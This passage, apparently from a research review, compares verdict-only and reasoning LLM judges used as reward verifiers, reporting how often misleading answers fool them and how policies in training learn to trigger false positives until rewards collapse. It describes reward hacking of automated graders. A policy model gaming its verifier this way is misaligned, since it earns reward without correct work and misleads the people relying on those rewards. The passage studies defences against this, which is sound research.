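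### Judges that return only a verdict

Huang and colleagues tested two versions of xVerify, a language model that judges answers without writing any reasoning, and both accepted at most about 1% of each main type of misleading answer. The fine-tuned judge that failed in training accepted between 10.6% and 35.0%, depending on the type. The proposed explanation is that text in the answer can influence a judge's written reasoning and lead it to the wrong verdict.

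This advantage also held in training. With xVerify reviewing Math-Verify's rejections, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate for the whole run, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose to 21.7%. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the xVerify model in this run had twice as many parameters as the judge that failed and was trained on different data.

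Other evidence suggests that a yes-or-no verdict alone isn't enough. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which a judge gave such verdicts and training on MATH collapsed in five of ten runs. The judge's developers then fine-tuned it on misleading inputs they had found by searching. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen across two datasets happened again. A new search still found inputs that the fine-tuned judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

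According to Gupta and Joshi, only seven studies have tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on a single task or a few models. Nobody had tested the corrections for known error rates, such as the one by Cai and colleagues, against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Those corrections assume fixed error rates, but in the arithmetic experiments the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps.
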